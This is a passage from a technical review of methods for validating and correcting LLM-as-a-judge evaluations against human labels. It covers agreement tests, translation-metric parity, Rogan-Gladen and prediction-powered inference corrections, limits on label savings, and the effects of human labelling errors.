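| Judge | Correlation | κ with people | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
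| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.862 | 0.792 | 0.41 | Human-like |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Not in top tier |
| GPT-4 | 0.811 | 0.723 | −1.73 | Not in top tier |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.809 | 0.720 | −1.85 | Not in top tier |

GPT-4-class models thus fall on both sides of the line, and older open models such as Mixtral 8x22B did better than GPT-4o.

The z-score cutoff of 1 is rather arbitrary. With the conventional 1.96, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 chat would all count as human-like. The study also has only three annotators, and so only three human kappas from which to estimate a standard deviation. Some of the z-scores are puzzling. Llama 3.1 70B has a positive z-score of 0.61, although its kappa of 0.798 is slightly below the human average of 0.801. The study recalculates the human baseline for each judge but doesn't explain why agreement among the same three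 people should change.

"Super-consistent" means that a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other, not that it repeats its own verdicts. Han and colleagues suggest that such a judge may be more reliable than a person or may miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ. Having less random error than a person is enough to make a judge super-consistent. The four models' kappas are at most 0.012 above the human average, so there is little difference to explain.

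### Human annotators ranked among translation metrics

In translation, researchers can rank people and metrics together when several people have rated the same output. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) did this for seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*. They used one set of expert MQM ratings as the gold labels and scored the other human ratings as if they came from metrics. They kept only passages where nobody had contributed to more than one set of ratings, because a person's agreement with their own ratings would inflate the human scores.

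The table shows some of the results for 2023. System-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy, and segment-level figures are tie-calibrated accuracy.

| Rater | English–German, system | English–German, segment | Chinese–English, system | Chinese–English, segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, second set | 0.932 | 0.577 | 0.952 | 0.529 |
| MQM, third set | 0.935 | 0.584 | 0.955 | 0.517 |
| MQM, fourth set | 0.889 | 0.467 | – | – |
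| ESA, first set | 0.904 | 0.467 | – | – |
| GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4) | 0.945 | 0.585 | 0.932 | 0.528 |
| xCOMET ensemble | 0.922 | 0.610 | 0.912 | 0.546 |

GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4 to mark translation errors, shared the top rank with human experts at the system level in both language pairs. At the segment level, where single translations are scored, it came close to the better human ratings. In 2024, another version of GEMBA beat human Error Span Annotation (ESA) ratings on English–Spanish at both levels, scoring 0.857 to their 0.801 for systems and 0.677 to 0.638 for segments.

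Proietti and colleagues nevertheless decline to conclude that metrics have reached human parity. One reason is that tie-calibrated accuracy favours continuous scores, while people give discrete ones. This may explain why people rank much lower at the segment level than at the system level, but it doesn't explain GPT-4's system-level results.

Some of the human ratings may also be poor. For English–German in 2023, most sets of human ratings ranked no higher than BLEU at the system level, which makes them a weak standard for judging parity with humans. Their low ranking could also be due to chance, because the comparison covers only 145 passages.

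The translations may have been too easy to tell apart by style alone. On English–Spanish, a sentinel metric that sees only the translation did as well as the human ESA ratings at ranking systems, and better at the segment level, so a metric can outscore a human annotator on this test without judging translations as well as a human does.

A metric may also rank high because its ratings resemble those of the particular people who produced the gold labels. Some metrics are trained on past MQM ratings, while ESA annotators follow different instructions, so a metric can match the MQM labels more closely than an ESA annotator does without being a better judge of translation. This objection applies less to a prompted GPT-4 than to a trained metric. Proietti and colleagues recommend harder texts, better annotations and several ratings per translation, which would make any human advantage easier to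 detect.

### Ten annotators and one judge

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* report, from November 2026, compares the judge TransRubric with ten professional annotators who had studied English. The annotators scored 651 translations from 0 to 100, three for each of 217 Chinese and English texts. TransRubric, using DeepSeek and Qwen models, scored every translation ten times. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to produce the gold label.

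Each text gives three pairs of translations, so there are also 651 pairs. TransRubric put 59.9% of them in the same order as the gold label, compared with an average of 54.7% for the annotators. It came fourth of the eleven raters, behind annotators with 61.3%, 60.4% and 60.1%. Third and fourth place differ by a single pair, and the top four are too close to rank.

The gold label should favour the annotators, because each contributed a tenth of it before the revisions. That makes the judge's lead over the average annotator more impressive. But the judge's score averages two models, and Tencent doesn't say whether it also averages the ten runs. Each annotator scored each translation only once, so part of the lead could come from comparing an average with single ratings.

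Tencent also reports that scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points across the ten people and 3.3 across the judge's ten runs. The first figure may include differences in people's standards, while the second measures only how much one judge's scores vary when it repeats the task. A fairer comparison would have one person rate the same translations repeatedly, or use ten different judges.

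### When the task needs experts

A judge can match the average annotator and still be inadequate if average annotators are not good enough for the task. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), which re-examined Microsoft's claim that its translation system had matched human translators, found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine translations. A judge that matched the non-experts would therefore have understated that gap. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* similarly concludes that better evaluation requires both better protocols and careful annotation by skilled linguists.

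The annotators of the Lesion dataset were undergraduates taking part in a project on medical images. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six of them overall, which is a reason to use it in place of another student but not in place of a dermatologist. It did well on colour, but it beat only one of the six on asymmetry and none on the irregularity of a lesion's border.

The usual reply is that most of the annotators a judge would replace are not experts either. Crowd workers or students do much of the labelling in research, and an expert may have time for only a small sample. Calderon and colleagues adapt their test to this case by comparing the labels of the judge and several non-experts with those of one expert. Suppose the judge matches the expert on 80 of 100 answers, a typical crowd worker matches on 72, and a second expert would match on 90. The judge is then a better choice than a crowd worker for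 labelling the remaining answers, but the second expert is better still if the budget allows.

This reply is convincing when researchers would really have hired non-experts. It doesn't justify replacing the professionals who provide MQM ratings, or the expert whose labels the judge has to match. The comparison is also easy to abuse, since a weak judge can look good when compared with careless workers. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe their annotators and report how well those annotators agreed with each other.

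### What the tests assume about the group

All these comparisons treat the group's shared view as the best available guide to the right answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a judge that always gives the majority label gets a perfect ρ_judge of 1 in their test, even if the majority is wrong. Errors that a judge shares with people therefore distort these tests just as they distort agreement with a gold label.

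The test is also informative only if the human annotators agree to some extent. If their labels are nearly random, replacing one person's labels with random ones changes little. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement among the annotators (alpha) fell below 0.1, so they recommend their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets in which people chose between generated outputs were below that threshold. On such datasets, a judge that passes may add little information, as would another human annotator.

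The overall view of a group of annotators can hide the views of a minority within it. The safety dataset DICES-350 records its annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models, each with its best prompt, passed the test when all annotators were treated as one group. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx annotators.

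Finally, the tests assume that another group of similar people would have given similar labels. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines three human evaluations, each of which other teams had repeated twice under closely matched conditions. In all three cases, one repeat agreed with the original and the other contradicted it. When people rated how informative meeting summaries were, the original ratings had a strong correlation with those from one repeat and a near-zero correlation with those from the other.

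Several panels of language models agreed with the original evaluation and the repeat that matched it, and Huidrom and Belz propose using such panels to identify the faulty repeat. Models can share errors, so their agreement is only suggestive, and one of the three evaluations compared only three systems. Even so, a judge that matched the people in one repeat would have failed against those in the other, so a judge that passes or fails against one small group may get a different result with another.

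## Estimating true quality with an imperfect judge

A judge that can't replace human annotators can still be useful if researchers know how it errs. If it is too generous, for instance, they can adjust its scores downwards. All the methods for doing this need some human labels, so a fair test compares their estimates with those from the human labels alone.

### Correcting a yes-or-no judge

When a judge marks each answer as pass or fail, its sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. If 60% of a model's answers are good, a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.75 passes 54% of all answers correctly (0.60 × 0.90) and another 10% by mistake (0.40 × 0.25). The observed pass rate is 64%, which is 4 points above the true 60%.

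In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening:

estimated rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.64 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.39/0.65, which is the true rate of 0.60.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to LLM judges and point out that the uncorrected rate can also be too low. The judge in the example overrates any model whose true pass rate is below 0.71 and underrates any above it. A model with a true rate of 0.90 gets 0.835, so its lead over the 60% model shrinks from 30 points to 19.5. The judge's errors multiply every gap between models by 0.65, the denominator of the formula. Statisticians call this number Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

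In practice, researchers have to estimate the two error rates by having people label a sample. Write p for the observed pass rate on n judged answers, θ for the corrected rate, q₁ for the sensitivity measured on m₁ good answers and q₀ for the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

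Suppose the judge marks 10,000 answers and people label another 200, of which 120 are good and 80 bad.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 0.64 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Corrected, error rates estimated from 200 labels | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.67 |

The uncorrected interval is narrow and misses the true rate. Uncertainty in the estimated error rates makes the corrected interval about five times as wide, and slightly wider than the interval from the human labels alone. A researcher with these 200 labels would do better to ignore the judge's 10,000 verdicts than to correct them this way.

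Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth using. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 0.5, both must be above about 0.85. If both are 0.90, the correction beats human labels alone for true rates between 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task.

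The correction removed most of the bias. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the Arena votes as calibration data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rates of six older models in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, far too wide to separate models of similar quality.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a more general method for combining a few real measurements with many machine predictions. Applied to a judge, prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average over a large set of items and adds the average gap between human and judge on a small labelled set:

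estimate = judge's mean over N items + mean of (human − judge) over n labelled items

If the judge passes 64% of the large set and is 4 points too generous on the labelled set, the estimate is 60%. The method doesn't need sensitivity or specificity, so it also works for ratings from 1 to 5. Its variance is:

variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

With thousands of judged items, the first term is tiny. The second is small if the gap between human and judge scores is similar on every item. A judge that scores every item exactly half a point too high adds nothing to the second term, but erratic errors increase it even if they average out to zero.

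*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, from not at all to as much as in ordinary PPI. With the best weight, and with ρ for the correlation between human and judge scores, the variance is:

variance = Var(human)/n × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

The next table shows the results of both methods for a model with a true pass rate of 60%, again with 10,000 judged and 200 labelled answers. The middle row is the judge from the earlier example. The other two judges pass the right share of answers overall but make different numbers of mistakes. Each margin is half the width of a 95% interval. The 200 human labels alone give a margin of 6.8 points.

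| Agreement with people | ρ | Margin, PPI | Margin, PPI++ | Human labels giving the same margin as PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.30 | 8.1 points | 6.5 points | 219 |
| 84% | 0.66 | 5.6 points | 5.1 points | 352 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 3.2 points | 3.1 points | 971 |

With the worst judge, ordinary PPI is less precise than the human labels alone, and PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge little weight. With the best judge, 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as 971 would alone. Even having the judge score an unlimited number of items would raise that figure only to 1,053.

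For the middle judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction had a margin of 7.8 points with the same data. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples whenever the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. It also shows that PPI++ with the best weight is then as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labelled answers only to measure the judge's errors, so it loses the information in the share of good answers among them, which is already an unbiased estimate of the pass rate.

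### The factor-of-two limit

With unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ makes n human labels worth n/(1 − ρ²). Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can beat this with yes-or-no scores. They then ask how high ρ can be when the judge is no better than the model it judges. Let a be the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the true label, and b the model's true score:

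if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

In that case 200 labels are worth at most 400, however many answers the judge scores.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge's verdict is correct on 90. The most useful judge of this kind fails all ten bad answers, but also ten good ones. Only half of its "fail" verdicts are correct, ρ² is 0.44, and 200 labels are as informative as 360 would be without the judge. A judge that passes all 100 answers also agrees with the true label 90% of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are bad, so high agreement doesn't guarantee any saving in labels.

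The limit can be much tighter. Suppose a judge model supplies the answer key for two-choice questions, and the model being tested is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too. Then combining the judge's scores with 200 ground-truth labels gives at most the precision of 225 ground-truth labels alone. The judge's raw scores would also rank such models in reverse order, because every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake.

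The proof assumes that researchers pick the items to label at random and use only the scores, not the items' content. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, though only for PPI. Labelling separately within each subject could do better in principle, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, this made little difference. Even when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, using its scores more than doubled the value of the labels in only six subjects.

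The most important condition is that a is no larger than b. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors could at most quadruple the value of the labels. The actual gain can be smaller. The best judge in the PPI table makes about 5 errors per 100 answers and the model makes 40, so the limit is about 17. The judge's correlation of 0.90 gives a factor of only about 5.

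A judge can be much more accurate than the model it evaluates when that model is weak or when checking an answer is easier than producing one. In the MMLU tests with yes-or-no scores, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

The theorem alone doesn't explain the MT-Bench result because its condition doesn't hold. A model that wins half its comparisons scores 0.5, well below GPT-4's 85% agreement with people. But when two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally in both directions, 85% agreement gives a correlation of only 0.70 and a factor of 1.96, so agreement must be slightly higher for the factor to exceed two.

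The best judges of 2026 are well past that point on questions with right answers. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.309 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.875. When the two possible verdicts are equally common, kappa is about the same as the correlation. With these values, 200 labels would be as informative as about 220 labels alone if GPT-4o were the judge, and about 850 if Opus were. However, GPT-4o wrote the answers in those pairs, so Opus was judging a weaker model. Opus would probably help less with a new model whose mistakes it would also make.

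The savings are much smaller for user preferences. In Han and Kim's study of Chatbot Arena votes, the best judge agreed with users about 70% of the time when it picked a winner. If its errors were balanced, combining its verdicts with 200 user votes would give an estimate about as precise as 240 user votes alone.

### Testing whether a model is good enough

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The test converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the failure rate the judge reports, then lowers that limit to allow for sampling error.

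Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful. The judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones. If exactly 10% were harmful, it would flag:

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

If the developer knew these error rates exactly and the judge had scored 10,000 replies, the chatbot would pass when the judge flagged fewer than 12.9% of them, which corresponds to a harmful rate of 9.3% after correcting for the judge's errors. If the error rates are instead estimated from 500 labelled replies, 50 of them harmful, the cutoff falls to 11.7%, or a corrected rate of 7.9%. A test using only the 500 human labels would require a harmful rate below 7.8%, so the judge hardly helps here.

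Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap". They prove that their test is always less likely to pass a safe model than a test with known error rates, and give a condition under which it beats using human labels alone. A better judge helps, especially one with few false alarms when most replies are harmless. In the example, 90% of the replies are harmless, so false alarms cause most of the uncertainty.

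They say the test keeps the risk of passing an unsafe model at a chosen level, such as 5%, even with limited data. Their theorem is slightly weaker, bounding the risk by 5% plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, the risk stayed at about 5%. The approximation is least reliable when failures are rare. If 1% of replies are harmful, 500 labeled replies include about five harmful ones, too few to measure how often the judge catches them.

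Tests based on PPI were usually more likely to pass a safe model in the same experiments. The main advantage of *Noisy but Valid* is that it reports the judge's error rates, so a developer can see whether missed failures or false alarms are the problem. Developers who use this information to choose a judge need fresh labels for the final test, because a judge picked for doing well on one sample will usually look better on that sample than it is.

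### Choosing which items people label

Before relying on a judge, researchers need to estimate its correlation with people, and this estimate can be very imprecise when there are only a few human labels. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) try to improve the estimate in *Metric Match* by more carefully choosing which items to label. Their method estimates how well the judge agrees with people, not the quality of the system it judges.

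The method starts by having several other language models score all the items, then calculates the judge's average correlation with them. Next, it draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can feasibly label and repeats the calculation on each. People label only the subset whose result is closest to that for the full set. For example, if the judge's correlation with the other models is 0.70 overall, a subset with 0.69 is better than one with 0.55 or 0.82.

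Unell and colleagues tested this with five judges, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on 15 sets of ratings from four datasets. With 5 to 50 labelled items, the average error in the estimated agreement was 18.7% lower than with random selection. Equivalently, the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error.

The advantage of *Metric Match* over random selection is less dependable in a single use. Averaged over 40 trials, its error was smaller in 83.8% of comparisons, but it was smaller in only 53.8% of individual trials, and in about half of those with 50 labels. The method is therefore most useful when labels are very scarce, such as when doctors must check medical summaries.

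Selecting items this way works only if a subset that is representative of how much models agree with each other is also representative of how much the judge agrees with people. This assumption could fail if the models share errors that people don't make. Unell and colleagues found that random selection did better on some sets of ratings, and they attribute this to a failure of the assumption. The selected items are also not a simple random sample, so the usual PPI interval doesn't strictly apply if researchers reuse those items to correct the judge's scores.

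### When error rates differ between systems

Measuring the judge's errors once and reusing the result avoids the expense of labelling a new sample for every model. Whether this works depends on what changes between the models.

Suppose researchers calibrate the judge from the first example on an old model with a true pass rate of 30%, then use it on a new one with a true rate of 60%. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 60%, but PPI gives 49.5%. On the old model, the judge passes 44.5% of answers, which is 14.5 points above the true rate. PPI subtracts those 14.5 points from the 64% that the judge passes on the new model. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, despite its larger variance.

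But sensitivity and specificity often change. A new model's wrong answers may be more convincing, or the judge may favour answers from its own model family. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 60%, and the judge's specificity is 0.75 for one but 0.60 for the other. The judge passes 64% of the first model's answers and 70% of the second's. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 60% and 69%, so the correction widens a false gap of 6 points to 9. Because the correction divides the error by J, it enlarges the error most when the judge is poor.

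*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
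| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong estimate much worse, and the interval clearly excluded the true value. Estimating them separately gave an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but it overestimated the lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. This may be due to the particular questions in the labelled sample. PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when the judge is poor, and it gave a similar lead, 13.7 points, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge.

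Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with a confidence interval for the difference. A clear difference, as in biology, is a good reason not to share error rates between models, but sharing can still mislead when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0, when its true lead was 0.3 points. PPI++ with separate labels estimated a deficit of 0.9 points, and its interval included the true value. The safest approach is therefore to label a sample from each model, although this doubles the labeling needed to compare two.

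A judge's error rates can also vary between kinds of answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a version that lets them differ between groups of outputs. That version can help if researchers know which groups matter and have enough information about the judge's errors in each.

### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the labels are wrong, the methods correct the judge towards the labellers' mistakes.

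Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good. The labellers pass all of these and 30% of the bad ones, or 72% of the answers in total, while a perfect judge passes 60%. PPI adds the 12-point gap between the labellers and the judge on the labelled set, which raises the estimate to 72%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the same result. Measured against the labels, the perfect judge has a sensitivity of 0.60/0.72 = 0.83 and a specificity of 1, so the corrected estimate is 0.60/0.83 = 0.72. More labels with the same errors would narrow the interval around 72% without moving the estimate towards 60%.

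If the labellers make the same kinds of error on two models, the better one still comes out ahead, though by less. Otherwise the order can change. Suppose they pass 40% of the first model's bad answers and none of the second's. If the first model is right 60% of the time, it scores 76% and beats the second, which is right 70% of the time.

Random labelling errors do less harm. If labellers get 10% of both good and bad answers wrong, the estimated rate in the first example is 58% instead of 60%. These errors also lower the correlation between the judge and the labels, so PPI saves fewer human labels.

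When crowd workers make systematic errors, researchers can treat them as the imperfect judge and use a smaller set of expert labels to correct the errors. Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limit then applies. If the crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the model it assesses, even unlimited crowd labels can at most double the value of the expert labels.
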